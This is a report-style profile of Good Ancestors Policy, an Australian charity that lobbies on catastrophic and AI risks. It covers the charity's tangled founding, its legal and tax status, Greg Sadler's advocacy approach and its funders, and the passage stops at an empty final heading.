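# Good Ancestors Policy: its founding, charitable structure and leadership under Greg Sadler

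## How Good Ancestors Policy was founded and what kind of charity it is

Good Ancestors Policy, now usually shortened to Good Ancestors, is a small Australian charity that tries to persuade the federal government to prepare for catastrophes. It has worked on pandemics, extreme natural disasters and, increasingly, the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. In a 2025 funding appeal, Good Ancestors said about 80% of its effort went to AI safety. Greg Sadler, a former public servant, runs the charity. Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker, has funded it.

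Good Ancestors mainly lobbies, with some supporting research. It explained in the appeal that its staff look for problems where a policy change would matter a great deal, political conditions make the change possible, and a small group can contribute. They adapt overseas research and proposals to Australian conditions. Then they argue for the change in public, through the media and allies such as church groups and unions (the "outside game"), and in private meetings with policy advisers and politicians (the "inside game").

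Much of the charity's thinking comes from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. Some of its members give priority to global catastrophic risks, which could cause harm worldwide, and especially to existential risks, which threaten human extinction or permanent damage to humanity's prospects. Their case rests on expected harm, which is probability multiplied by consequence. In a submission to the Department of Home Affairs from around 2023, Good Ancestors explained that a hazard with a 50% chance of killing 100 people in a year and one with a 5% chance of killing 1,000 both have an expected harm of 50 lives a year. It estimated that pandemics kill an average of about 190 people a year in Australia and bushfires 7.5, but called this a crude sketch that might be right to an order of magnitude.

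There are two partly correct accounts of how Good Ancestors Policy began. One traces it to a blogger's grant to a political operative, and the other to a separate charity called the Good Ancestors Project.

### The grant to Nathan Ashby

In December 2021 Scott Alexander, the American author of the blog Astral Codex Ten, announced the first winners of his ACX Grants programme, chosen from 656 applications. One winner, listed only as "NA", was Nathan Ashby. *ACX Grants Results* describes him as an experienced Australian political operative, on first-name terms with several federal politicians, who commented on the blog as AshLael. The $90,000 grant paid for a year of his time but was not tied to a specific project. Ashby was interested in promoting effective altruism, either by lobbying or by training others to do it. Alexander admitted to having "no idea what to do with him right now" and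 asked readers for suggestions.

Later descriptions make the grant sound more defined than it was at first. By November 2022 it had a title, "Biosecurity And Existential Safety Lobbying In Australia". In Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates*, from 2025, Alexander called it an exploratory grant to start an organisation. The original announcement doesn't mention an organisation. Alexander paid one man to find something useful to do, and the work of building an organisation came afterwards.

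Ashby's first organisation was the Institute for Effective Policy, which he founded with Austen Erickson and Susan Pennings. When Astral Codex Ten published its one-year updates in November 2022, the group was seeking an amendment to a disaster-funding bill so that the money could also go to longer-term risks. It was also trying to build a "broader and more unified" effective altruist policy community in Australia. The federal government had invited the group to a national summit on risk resilience, which the update attributes to its work on long-term catastrophic risks. Alexander was summarising grantees' own reports, so this explanation comes from the Institute. Most grantees also rated their progress out of ten, but the Institute's entry has a question mark instead of a score.

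The next record is a grant from the second round of ACX Grants, in early 2024. The grant text on Manifund, a funding platform, credits Ashby and his team with victories on pandemic preparedness, charitable tax deductions and AI safety. According to the same text, Ashby now recommends "his colleague Greg Sadler at Good Ancestors Project" to continue the work. A year later, in Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), Alexander wrote that Ashby's work "eventually evolved (it's complicated)" into Good Ancestors, but he did not explain the complication.

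### The Good Ancestors Project

Whatever the Institute was, it did not simply change its name. On 7 September 2022 the Senate sent the same disaster-funding bill to a committee, which took submissions until 7 October, according to the Parliament of Australia. The committee's list, also published by the Parliament, includes separate submissions from the Good Ancestors Project (submission 4) and the Institute for Effective Policy (submission 8), which asked for much the same thing. The list is better evidence than anything a grantee or funder wrote later, because neither group compiled it.

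Good Ancestors now treats the Project's submission as its own. *Disaster ready fund*, a page on the charity's website, presents the submission under initials that fit both charities and directs readers to submissions from "other related individuals and organisations", presumably including the Institute. The two names also overlap in the submission to Home Affairs, where Good Ancestors introduces itself as Good Ancestors Policy, an Australian charity, but its footnotes cite its earlier work on the disaster bill and on a review of defence strategy as web pages of The Good Ancestors Project.

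It is less clear who founded the Project. At least three people had ties to it. Nathan Sherburn, who is from Melbourne and later joined the Good Ancestors team, lists the Project as his affiliation on the Effective Altruism Forum. Bradley Tjandra handled a sale of its furniture. Luke Freeman, the former chief executive of Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to effective charities, is listed as one of its directors. Any of the three might have been a founder, but these ties are not enough to establish that.

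In an appeal on Giving What We Can's website, the Good Ancestors Project offered its excess office furniture to raise money for three longtermist funds, which give great weight to the welfare of future generations. The appeal had raised $798 of its $2,000 goal. The sum is small, but the aim of funding other organisations is consistent with the Project's later accounts.

CivicGraph's *The Good Ancestors Project Ltd* republishes those accounts from Australian charity-register data. In 2023 the Project received about A$1.3 million in donations, spent nearly all of it and ended the year with a deficit of A$3,246. It reported two staff and one volunteer, and listed only "other charities" as beneficiaries. With so few staff, it was probably passing most of the money on, though the summary does not break down the spending.

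The same entry lists the Wollemi Foundation's website as the Project's, but does not otherwise mention the foundation. Sherburn's profile and Tjandra's email address both connect the Project with goodancestors.org.au, which now belongs to the policy charity, according to CivicGraph's *Good Ancestors Policy Ltd*. The policy charity therefore probably took over the public name and website, while the older company kept its legal name and began to operate as the Wollemi Foundation. The register data are also consistent with the foundation being a separate venture that uses the Project as its legal entity.

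### Where the two accounts meet

By early 2024, then, Ashby and Sadler were colleagues of some sort, and the two lines shared an agenda. The 2024 grant text credits Ashby's team with influence on pandemic preparedness and tax deductions. In its 2025 appeal, Good Ancestors claimed to have persuaded the government to change the rules of a fund so that it could support work on catastrophic risks, and to have secured recommendations on tax-deductible giving in government reviews. These look like the same campaigns, or at least overlapping ones, so either the people worked together closely or the later organisation inherited the earlier one's record.

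What happened between November 2022 and early 2024 is undocumented. The Institute may have merged into one of the Good Ancestors bodies, closed, or lapsed when its founders moved on. "Colleague" could mean that Ashby worked at the Project or only that he and Sadler lobbied on the same issues. In an undated forum comment, Sherburn asked about the downsides of "uniting under a shared vision" in Australia, weighing the agility and independence of several small organisations against the risks of one large one. He named no organisations, so the comment shows only that someone in this circle was thinking about consolidation.

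Good Ancestors Policy most likely grew out of two efforts. Alexander funded an experienced lobbyist to work on catastrophic risk for a year, and some of the lobbyist's work and contacts passed to Sadler. The name, website and first Senate submission came from the Project. Alexander has a fair claim that funding the lobbyist led to the organisation's work, but a much weaker claim that it led to the organisation itself.

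### Two companies with nearly the same name

There are legally two charities, each with its own Australian Business Number (ABN), the identifier that government registers use. The differences below come from CivicGraph's copies of the register data, dated 19 June 2026.

| | The Good Ancestors Project Ltd | Good Ancestors Policy Ltd |
|---|---|---|
| ABN | 94660287963 | 23664195484 |
| Location | Parkdale, Victoria | Parkdale, Victoria |
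| Stated purpose | Education | Education |
| Beneficiaries | Other charities | Adults, youth, the unemployed, people overseas, the general community |
| Board entries | Three directors, one secretary | Four directors |
| Directors with other board seats | Two, including Luke Freeman | Two, unnamed |
| Website | wollemifoundation.org.au | goodancestors.org.au |

CivicGraph does not list registration dates, but the companies' ABNs suggest that the Project is older. The last nine digits of a company's ABN are normally its company number, and the corporate regulator issues those numbers roughly in sequence. Good Ancestors Policy was active by 2023 at the latest, since it has accounts for that year and EAGxAustralia's *Effective policy in Australia* (2023), the notes for a conference panel, introduces Sadler as its chief executive. The 2024 grant text that placed Sadler at the Project therefore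 used an old or informal name. In 2025, Alexander called the grantee "Good Ancestors Australia", which is not the legal name of either company.

The boards are harder to compare. According to its *Privacy Policy*, the Australian Charities and Not-for-profits Commission (ACNC), the national regulator, must by law collect and publish information about each charity's "Responsible People", those who govern it. CivicGraph reproduces their roles but only one name, Freeman's. Each company has two directors who also sit on other boards, but the data do not show whether they are the same two people. Freeman had joined the staff of Good Ancestors by 2025, but that does not mean he sits on its board, and his other directorship could be at another organisation.

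Describing the policy work as "part of" the Project was probably accurate in October 2022, when the Project made the Senate submission under its own name and policy was one of its programmes. The description no longer fitted once Good Ancestors Policy Ltd existed, because the new company has its own board and reports its own income and spending. It would be a subsidiary only if the Project controlled it, for instance through a right to appoint most of its directors, and nothing in the register data points to such a right. "Sister charity" is the better term, since the two are separate companies in the same Melbourne suburb with a common origin and possibly some common directors. The Project's A$1.3 million in 2023 was therefore not the policy charity's money, and the two sets of accounts should not be added together.

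The stated purposes are general. Neither entry mentions catastrophic risk or AI, and "education" covers many Australian charities. CivicGraph also labels the Project a "small" charity, but its income is A$1.3 million and the ACNC's small category stops at A$500,000. The label and the accounts may be from different years.

### What charity law lets it do

An organisation whose main activity is lobbying can be a charity under Australian law. In 2010 the High Court ruled in favour of Aid/Watch, a group that campaigned over the quality of Australia's foreign aid, and held that generating public debate about such a question by lawful means can be a charitable purpose. The Charities Act 2013 went further, making it a charitable purpose to promote or oppose a change in law, policy or practice, provided that doing so serves another charitable purpose. Those other purposes include advancing education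 and advancing the safety or security of the Australian public, and the second seems a closer match for what Good Ancestors does.

A charity may not have the purpose of promoting or opposing a political party or candidate, but it may publish information about their policies and criticise or rank those policies. Good Ancestors can therefore ask a minister for new AI rules, brief opposition MPs, give evidence to a Senate committee and tell voters which party has the better policy on pandemics.

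The test concerns purpose, which leaves some room for judgement. A charity is not disqualified merely because a party benefits from its campaign on an issue. But a pattern of activity that makes sense only as electioneering would be evidence of a forbidden purpose, regardless of the purposes listed in the charity's constitution. A group that depends on access to both sides of politics also has a tactical reason to avoid anything close to electioneering.

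### Why gifts to it were not tax deductible

Donors to a registered charity can claim a deduction only if the charity also has deductible gift recipient status. Australian tax law grants this status only to organisations that fit a listed category or that Parliament has listed by name. Good Ancestors' *Donation FAQs* says that gifts to the charity are not deductible because the law excludes charities "tackling existential risks, protecting future generations, or improving wellbeing". This is slightly imprecise. Existential risk is left out because no general category covers it, not because the law singles it out. Some charities that improve wellbeing do qualify, including those that relieve poverty or promote the prevention of disease. Environmental groups that campaign hard on policy can also receive deductible gifts, so advocacy is not the obstacle.

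Good Ancestors suggests that donors reduce their gift by the amount they would have saved in tax if it were deductible. For a donor who pays 30 cents of tax on each extra dollar of income, a deductible gift of A$1,000 costs A$700 after tax. If that donor followed the advice and gave Good Ancestors A$700, they would be no worse off, but the charity would receive A$300 less than a charity whose gifts are deductible.

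Large donors face a higher barrier because many wealthy Australians give through private ancillary funds, a kind of family foundation with tax advantages. These funds may give only to deductible gift recipients, so they cannot support a catastrophic-risk charity without that status. In its 2025 appeal, Good Ancestors blamed the difficulty of funding such work in Australia on charity law and a lack of major philanthropy. Charity law probably explains some of that lack. It also helps explain why an American blogger and an American foundation have been so prominent in the history of an Australian lobby group.

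The position seems to have held into 2025. In that appeal, the charity listed among its successes that government reviews had recommended wider deductibility, including for catastrophic risk reduction, but nothing changes for donors until Parliament or the government acts on the recommendation. The FAQ page is undated, so donors can check the current status by entering the policy charity's ABN, not the Project's, in the government's ABN Lookup, which shows whether an organisation is a deductible gift recipient and from what date.

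## Greg Sadler's move from government and how he leads

Greg Sadler worked for the Australian government for about 15 years, largely on security, before he became an advocate. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where he posts as Greg S, he says he spent those years in the "national security community", including a post in the Prime Minister's Department and another as a senior adviser to the Home Affairs Minister. Good Ancestors' 2025 appeal lists senior positions in catastrophic risk reduction, the COVID-19 response, cyber and critical infrastructure security, and counter-terrorism, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The author's note to Open Forum's *Time for an Australian AI safety institute?*, a reprint of one of his articles, adds disaster planning and assessing the risks of foreign interference.

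These accounts are compatible, but they all seem to come from Sadler or his charity. None includes dates or the minister's name. The appeal also includes his time as a "senior political adviser" in his public service career, which is a little loose. Public servants must serve governments of either party impartially, while ministers employ their advisers as political staff under a separate law. Experience in both roles is useful to a lobbyist, who needs to know how a department prepares advice and how a minister's office decides what to do with it. The adviser role also means that Sadler once worked for one side of politics, but his biographies don't specify which.

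It is unclear exactly when he took over at Good Ancestors. He was probably running it by 29 June 2023, when he described himself on the forum as the manager of a small "EA organisation". His talk at that year's EAGxAustralia conference, *Good Ancestors* (2023), was subtitled "12 months of Australian policy advocacy". The work therefore dates back to 2022, the year of the Good Ancestors Project's Senate submission, though someone else may have led it for part of that time. In an undated comment about public events, Sadler sent readers to a newsletter page that still carried the Project's name, so he may well have started at the Project.

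Sadler's biographies don't explain why he left government. His forum profile goes straight from his 15 years in government to "I now work full-time advocating for longtermist policies in Australia". It seems unlikely that he was disillusioned with the public service, because in the same profile he offers to help other people join it, including those in the middle or late in their careers. His comments about lobbying are a better clue to why he left.

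### Why he wants effective altruists to lobby together

Sadler thinks that governments "hold most of the levers" on nearly everything effective altruists care about. He gave the example of insecticide-treated bed nets, which protect people from malaria and have long been a favourite cause of the movement. He argued that many countries could solve the world's shortage of nets on their own if they wanted to. If he is right, persuading one government could achieve more than years of private giving.

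He also argues for lobbying a middle-sized country like Australia. He wrote that anyone who has taken part in international negotiations knows how easily one or two countries can damage a consensus. Australia therefore matters to a global agreement on AI partly because it could obstruct one.

As a public servant and ministerial adviser, Sadler was a target of campaigns by global charities, and they impressed him. He usually cites Save the Children. He credited it with access to the leaders of dozens of countries and influence over international agreements, and thought it probably had fewer people and less money than effective altruism. That comparison is almost certainly wrong, since Save the Children has more than 20,000 staff and an income of over US$2 billion a year. Its early history better supports his point about influence. In 1924, when the charity was five years old, the League of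 Nations adopted a declaration on children's rights that the charity's founder, Eglantyne Jebb, had drafted. The United Nations declaration that Sadler mentions grew out of that text.

Another forum user objected that Save the Children's power comes from popular support, since it can plausibly claim to speak for the public and do political damage to those who ignore it. Sadler replied that plenty of niche interest groups get what they want without popular support, and that a simple message about bed nets could be popular enough anyway. His first point is more relevant to Good Ancestors, but niche groups do best when they have no organised opposition. Pandemic planning comes closer to meeting that condition than AI regulation, where technology companies also lobby.

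A second objection was that effective altruism is a poor brand for lobbying. It looks elitist, with billionaires trying to influence how governments spend taxes, and it was still open to attack over FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022 and whose founder had been one of the movement's main donors. Sadler answered that advocates benefit from other people's good work. He wanted to be able to tell a government that the movement asking for aid money had also achieved several other things, and he argued that groups lose this advantage when they distance themselves from one another. In a separate comment, he promised to keep attaching the movement's name to his own work, "appropriately", so that others could share the credit.

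He has not always done so in public. The author's note on Open Forum describes Good Ancestors as a charity that makes practical recommendations on Australia's biggest risks, and does not mention effective altruism. The omission is not improper, and a two-sentence note has little room. But an official who knows Sadler only from such articles would have no reason to credit the movement with anything.

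His other argument for larger organisations comes from managing a small one. In June 2023, Gooen (2023) complained in *Downsides of Small Organizations in EA* that a handful of funders were supporting many tiny charities, which made it hard to move staff between projects or to run any of them well. Sadler strongly agreed. He wrote that small charities struggle to offer parental leave, stable jobs or room for promotion, so only people who can tolerate the risk will work for them, and the movement becomes less diverse. He knew whom he wanted to recruit in Australia, but the "bizarre series of runways and grants" that paid for his organisation was a "massive turn-off" to them. He would have preferred funders to pool their Australian money in one or a few organisations and to set priorities through agreements with the boards.

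A commenter, Jason, pointed out that short grants are a choice made by funders, who could give small charities longer ones, and that a merged charity would still depend on the same few donors. Sadler mostly accepted this, but thought that size would still help a little. Ten organisations with ten six-month grants will each hire one person on a short contract, and if that person falls ill, the work stops. A single organisation with the same money might employ five or six researchers for a year and move them between projects as needed. Jason's point seems stronger, because most of what Sadler disliked about his own position came from the length and uncertainty of the grants, and a merger would not by itself change either.

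Sadler conceded that centralising has risks and called the choice a "give and take", but he did not spell the risks out. Others did. His comments on governments and Save the Children answered MacAskill's *Decision making and decentralisation in EA* (2023), in which William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped to found the movement, came down tentatively on the side of decentralising further. MacAskill's worries were that:

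- a movement with one central organisation could collapse along with it;
- the views of a few early leaders could become fixed, including their mistakes;
- people would leave useful work undone because they assumed that the centre had it covered; and
- a central body would have little power to enforce its plans, because anyone can start a project and call it effective altruism.

MacAskill thought a more centralised movement would be better at dealing with bad actors. Sadler similarly argues that good governance needs a "centre-of-mass", and that strong national or specialist bodies could enforce standards that scattered grant recipients cannot.

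Angelina Li raised the most awkward objection for Sadler under Gooen's post, after going through a list of effective altruist organisations to look for possible mergers. Li found fewer than expected, and thought that regional and policy groups had some of the best reasons to stay separate. A local advocacy group may not want to look like a branch of an international movement, and a scandal at one policy group does less damage to others if they are formally separate. Good Ancestors is a regional policy group. Sadler's argument is stronger for pooling money and staff within Australia than for forming a single worldwide movement with one voice.

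### The inside and outside game

Sadler runs a small organisation that relies on the influence of others. Good Ancestors looks for what it calls a "policy window", political scientists' term for a short period when a problem has the government's attention, a workable solution is available and the politics are favourable.

Sadler took this approach in an article he co-wrote in October 2023, just after the government had begun an independent review of its intelligence agencies. *Putting global catastrophic risk on the Australian intelligence community's radar* appeared in The Strategist, a website run by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a security think tank. It drew on a report in which the American intelligence community had warned the new Biden administration about existential threats. The article put the annual chance of nuclear war at about 1%, which it called roughly a coin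 toss by 2100. That arithmetic is sound if the risk stays constant, since the chance of avoiding war for 77 years is then 0.99 to the power of 77, or about 46%. The article adapted the American idea to Australia by suggesting that a phrase about global catastrophic risk be added to section 7 of the act that sets out the duties of the Office of National Intelligence. Failing that, it suggested that the review find such risks to be already within the agencies' scope. A reviewer could adopt either suggestion without accepting every estimate in the article.

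Sadler is also willing to hold back when a proposal isn't ready. On the forum he wrote that the evidence on far-UVC, a form of ultraviolet light that can kill airborne germs and may be safe to use in occupied rooms, was still too uncertain for Good Ancestors to advocate anything specific. He suspected that governments would be slow to buy equipment useful only in a pandemic, however good the cost-benefit case, and more open to something that also cut ordinary colds and flu. Good Ancestors later said it had coordinated calls by public health leaders for, among other things, research funding for new ways of cleaning indoor air. That is a smaller request, and it addresses the gap in evidence Sadler had identified.

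Once it has a proposal, the charity works directly with decision-makers while also building public pressure. By 2025 its allies in the public campaigning included animal advocates, youth groups, churches and unions. These groups have their own members, so they supply some of the popular support that Sadler's critic on the forum thought he lacked. The charity had also started doing original research, partly, it said, to boost its credibility.

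Good Ancestors offered two signs that this was working. Its meetings with elected officials had risen roughly tenfold in a year, and officials said they had heard "similar" ideas elsewhere, which the charity attributed to its outside game. Neither is strong evidence. The charity gave no starting figure for the meetings, and a rise from two to twenty would mean less than one from twenty to two hundred. Officials might also have heard similar ideas because many people were discussing AI by then. The charity said it could not share all its evidence publicly, which is reasonable for private briefings but leaves outsiders unable to check the most important part of the work.

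Effective altruists admire the "scout mindset", Julia Galef's term for trying to see what is true rather than defending a position as a soldier would. Posting on the forum as Greg S, Sadler argued that the community should move "a portion" of its time from scouting to soldiering as AI risks become more concrete and nearer. In his view, scouts find problems and solutions, but somebody then has to do the grinding work of getting a solution through politics. A group campaigning for a fixed demand risks becoming slow to notice when the demand is wrong. Sadler's caution about far-UVC suggests that he knows this, at least where the evidence is thin.

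### Arguing from national security

Sadler is the charity's main public voice. Good Ancestors says he has given oral evidence to the Senate and discussed AI safety on television and radio, but does not list the occasions. He wrote or co-wrote at least seven articles for The Strategist between October 2023 and February 2026. In January 2026 he talked about existential risks from AI on the podcast *Burning Platforms*, according to Per Capita's *Long Game with Greg Sadler* (2026). Per Capita is a progressive think tank whose audience probably overlaps little with The Strategist's.

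The best example of how he argues is *As tensions grow, an Australian AI safety institute is a no-brainer* (2025), which The Strategist published on 8 April, shortly before a federal election. An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI systems and advises on their risks. Sadler opened with Australia's unmet commitments under the Seoul Declaration, a 2024 international statement on AI, rather than with the dangers of AI. He wrote that Australia was the only signatory yet to meet its commitments. He argued that this was a bad time to let down partners such as Britain, South Korea and the European Union, because global norms were eroding.

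Sadler said that China had created its own institute and signalled that it wanted to work with Western ones. The United States was deregulating its technology companies and racing China to build artificial general intelligence, a system that would rival human thinking. The companies were therefore less likely to deal with dangers such as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control at the source, so Australia would need its own expertise. He added that relying on other countries' expertise would be risky because governments had already used dependence in other areas of security as leverage.

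The article compares an institute with an Australian AI Act. Sadler thought an act had merit but faced a "rocky political path", because an American industry association whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and X had already complained to President Trump about Australia's plans to regulate high-risk AI. He thought an institute would protect Australian interests without provoking the same opposition. He suggested using "security" in its name, as Britain had recently done.

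This is a good argument for a reader who cares about alliances and doesn't already worry about AI, but its opening claim is too strong. In the Seoul Declaration, governments supported efforts to create or expand safety institutes, research programmes or other relevant bodies. That set an expectation that Australia would do something, but it wasn't a firm promise to build an institute.

Sadler also cited a letter from AI experts as a sign that "domestic pressure is building". The letter came from Australians for AI Safety, a campaign for which he has been a spokesperson. The campaign's announcement, *Australians for AI Safety launches new election campaign*, quotes him making the same point about Australia's unmet obligations. The experts' support was real, but Sadler had helped create the pressure he cited, and his public campaigning was supporting his work with policymakers. The body of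 the article does not mention his role in the campaign, and readers could have judged the letter better had they known about it.

Events followed the path he had recommended. The government announced an institute in late 2025, according to Information Age's *Bravo Australia to establish AI Safety Institute*. In December it decided against a standalone AI law, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *From Algorithm to Biology*. Sadler had correctly judged that an institute would be easier to get than a law. His article may not have changed anyone's mind, though, since several allied countries already had institutes and ministers had their own reasons to prefer the cheaper and less contentious option.

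### His other roles

Sadler is secretary of Effective Altruism Australia, the movement's national organisation. He also calls himself the founder of its environmental offshoot, Effective Altruism Australia: Environment, though the notes to his 2023 talk say that he "helped found" it. In its 2025 appeal, Good Ancestors listed him on the "boards or advisory boards" of four charities, without saying which kind of seat he held at each:

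- Effective Altruism Australia;
- Global Shield, which lobbies governments to reduce global catastrophic risk;
- ALLFED, the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which studies how to feed people after a catastrophe such as a nuclear war; and
- Ashgro, which provides administrative support to AI safety projects.

All four belong to effective altruism or to the small field of catastrophic risk that grew up around it. The churches and unions in the outside game are allies on particular issues, while Sadler's formal ties are to people who already share his priorities. These ties help a small charity, which can draw on ALLFED's research or learn from Global Shield's lobbying in other countries. They also informally provide some of the coordination he had wanted from mergers.

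However, these organisations may seek money from the same funders, and a director of two charities can face a conflict of interest when the charities compete for a grant or work together on a contract. Australian charities must take reasonable steps to ensure their directors disclose such conflicts. Nothing in the appeal suggests that one has arisen. An advisory seat would also carry less responsibility than a directorship.

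## Funding, staff and growth since 2022

In 2023 Good Ancestors Policy had six volunteers and the equivalent of one full-time employee. It received A$695,000, spent A$146,000 and ended the year with a surplus of A$549,000 and assets of A$700,000, according to CivicGraph's copy of its return to the ACNC. The copy dates from June 2026 but contains no accounts after 2023, although charities must report every year. Funders' announcements are therefore the best guide to the charity's growth after 2023, though they show only what it received, not what it spent.

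### The 2023 appeal

In 2023, one of the charity's donors thought it might well close. The charity was raising money on Manifund, where selected donors called regrantors give away budgets allotted to them. One regrantor gave US$5,000 and wrote out the reasons for and against the grant.

The regrantor thought that policy work can achieve a lot, though outsiders often struggle to see the results. Australian policy looked neglected because most donors are in Britain and the United States. A few people might have more influence in a small country, and Australia's ties to both countries could make it a good place to test policies for others to copy. Chelsea Liang, who had worked at Good Ancestors, gave the example of plain tobacco packaging, which Australia was the first country to require and more than 20 others now require too.

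The example shows that an Australian law can spread. It is weaker evidence of what a tiny charity can do, because a health minister and a long-established tobacco control movement backed plain packaging. Any country can also apply such a rule to the cigarettes in its own shops, but Australia would find it much harder to enforce a rule on how American companies train their AI systems.

The regrantor also trusted Sadler's judgement that he could do more good outside the public service, which is the closest available explanation of why he left. Another supporter, Joel, had praised Sadler's understanding of Australian policymaking and worried about the incentives if his work went unfunded. Joel presumably meant that other officials would be less willing to leave secure jobs if they saw Sadler run out of money.

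The regrantor's main reservation was that the grant might make no difference. They preferred to fund projects that would otherwise stall, and thought it "reasonably likely" that Good Ancestors would shut down anyway. The US$5,000 (about A$7,500) was what remained in the regrantor's budget. It covered less than three weeks of the charity's spending that year, so it was most useful as a show of support that might persuade other funders.

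Joel also doubted that Australian policy mattered much to catastrophic risk. The regrantor shared this doubt only slightly and was more concerned about hits-based giving, which means backing long shots in the hope that a few have very large successes. The regrantor's own work and an earlier grant to another policy project were already speculative, and Australian advocacy seemed more speculative than direct research. This gave the regrantor a reason to diversify, but it wouldn't apply to a donor whose other grants were safer.

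The regrantor disclosed that Liang was a friend and colleague, and that Sadler had once advised on a vaccine project they worked on together. The conflict was minor, but it meant some of the case for the charity came from a former insider.

The fear of closure is hard to reconcile with the 2023 accounts. At that year's rate of spending, A$700,000 would have lasted almost five years. The simplest explanation is that a large grant arrived after the regrantor wrote but before the accounting year ended, which would explain both the surplus and the charity's survival. This is most plausible if the year ended in December. If it ended on 30 June, as it does for many Australian charities, the money may already have been in the bank when the regrantor wrote, but Sadler might have been unable to spend it on salaries because it was tied to a particular project or intended for someone else.

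The charity recorded A$27,000 of its income, about 4%, as donations. The other A$668,000 could include government funding, sales of services or "other" revenue. Charities sometimes record foundation grants as "other" revenue, so the low donations figure doesn't rule out a large philanthropic grant. A charity of this size must give the ACNC a reviewed or audited financial report, and the notes to that report would be the best place to check where the remaining income came from.

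### Larger grants from 2024

In February 2024 Scott Alexander awarded Sadler US$65,000 for policy advocacy, in a round where most grants were between US$1,000 and US$100,000, according to Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2024* (2024). Manifund's *ACX Grants 2024* lists the same amount. The grant was smaller than the US$90,000 Ashby received in 2021, but it went to an organisation that already had a programme of work.

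In a June 2025 progress report, Sadler credited the grant with helping the charity give evidence on AI safety to a Senate inquiry alongside Google, Microsoft and Facebook. He said Good Ancestors was the only non-profit to give oral evidence. That is doubtful as worded, because Senate inquiries routinely hear from unions, professional bodies and other non-profits. He may have meant the only AI safety charity, or the only non-profit at a particular hearing. The charity had also worked with government on cybersecurity, biosecurity, consumer law and automated decisions.

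In his comments on the report, Alexander in effect answered Joel's doubt about Australia. He argued that middle-sized countries have some say in international standards, and that companies will usually comply with reasonable rules in any significant market. He also thought that even one new national AI safety institute would noticeably enlarge the field, because governments spend so little on it. His claim about companies is the most doubtful, since a company can also delay a product or withhold it from a market whose rules it dislikes. His claim about an institute has held up better, since the Australian government announced one later that year.

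Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, gave a larger sum in the second half of 2024. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists US$171,000 for general support of Good Ancestors Policy Ltd. The fund's recommenders estimate how much good each additional dollar would do at each applicant. Tallinn decides how much weight to give each recommender, software simulates the resulting grants, and he can then adjust the amounts.

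All US$171,000 came from the main track, which had six recommenders. Two smaller tracks recommended nothing, but they focused on fairness and freedom. Some of the main panel evidently rated the charity highly, but a calculation averaging the views of all twelve recommenders gave it nothing, which is more telling than the smaller tracks' decisions. Alexander was on the main panel, though the announcement does not show which applicants he favoured.

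The largest award came from Open Philanthropy, which has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. Longterm Wiki's *Good Ancestors Policy*, an entry in a database of grants, dates it to December 2024. There are three versions of the amount, all in US dollars:

- Open Philanthropy's page about the award gives two grants totalling US$582,000 over two years.
- Open Philanthropy's general list of grants gives US$580,236.
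- Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Open Philanthropy's giving, reports a single grant of US$522,036 over two years.

Rounding or a currency adjustment could explain the small gap between the first two figures. The third is US$58,200 below the figure in the general list, so Good Ventures may have left out the smaller of the two grants, perhaps because another donor paid it. Whichever figure is correct, the award changed the scale of the charity. US$582,000 was then worth a little over A$900,000, or about A$450,000 a year, roughly three times what Good Ancestors had spent in 2023.

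In 2025 Astral Codex Ten announced a second grant of US$65,000 to Sadler, one of 42 chosen from 654 applications. Alexander now called the organisation one of the most influential in Australian AI safety. He also saw Australia as a base for influencing Pacific island states, which are tiny but each have a vote at the United Nations.

In its 2025 appeal, Good Ancestors said that the UK government's AI Security Institute had funded its work on "novel AI risks", but did not give the amount. The funding suggests that a specialist agency thought the charity could do useful research, which is a different kind of endorsement from a gift by an effective altruist donor. Good Ancestors was taking this money while urging Australia to create its own AI institute.

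| Date | Funder | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | A Manifund regrantor | US$5,000 |
| February 2024 | ACX Grants | US$65,000 |
| Second half of 2024 | Jaan Tallinn | US$171,000 |
| December 2024 | Open Philanthropy, over two years | US$582,000 |
| 2025 | ACX Grants | US$65,000 |
| By the 2025 appeal | UK AI Security Institute | Not stated |

Tallinn does not seem to have repeated his grant the following year. Good Ancestors is absent from the list in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). The list covers only successful applicants, so the charity may have applied unsuccessfully or not applied.

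### From one employee to a team

By 2025 Sadler had at least three colleagues. Good Ancestors said recent grants had allowed it to recruit Luke Freeman, the former head of Giving What We Can, and Emily Grundy, who had researched AI governance at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Nathan Sherburn was also on the team. Liang had left by the 2023 campaign. Liang's job may have been at the Project, because the regrantor who mentioned it used initials that fit both Good Ancestors charities.

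The charity didn't say whether all its staff worked full time. In 2023 it spent A$146,000 with one full-time employee. At that rate, four would cost A$584,000 a year. Each ACX grant was worth about A$100,000, not enough to cover one employee for a year at that rate. Funding from Open Philanthropy and Tallinn probably made the expansion possible.

The two-year length of the Open Philanthropy award may have mattered as much as its size. Sadler had complained in June 2023 that short grants were putting off the people he wanted to hire. Two years of funding provides less security than a public service job, but it is enough to make a reasonable offer to someone with other options.

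The charity also brought in researchers without adding them to its permanent staff. Over the southern summer of 2024-25 it ran a fellowship with the AI Governance Taskforce of Arcadia Impact, another non-profit. Seven fellows wrote two papers under a research manager, Gareth Kindler, according to Good Ancestors' *AI Governance Summer Fellowship*. One paper argued that Pacific island countries could protect themselves from AI risks by voting together in international forums, as they had campaigned together on climate change. Alexander later gave much the same argument for funding the charity, and he may well have got it from this paper.

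The other paper proposed that Australia set up an AI Safety and Security Institute to coordinate research, advise the government and handle AI's risks to national security. The government could later expand it into a regional initiative that helped neighbouring countries build their own expertise. Good Ancestors noted that the papers did not necessarily represent its own recommendations, but Sadler also argued for a national institute in The Strategist that April, and he too wanted "security" in its name.

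It is unclear whether the 2025 team is still in place in late 2026. CivicGraph's June 2026 entry lists four directors, but a charity's directors are often unpaid and need not work there, so the number of directors is not evidence about staff.

### Dependence on foreign donors

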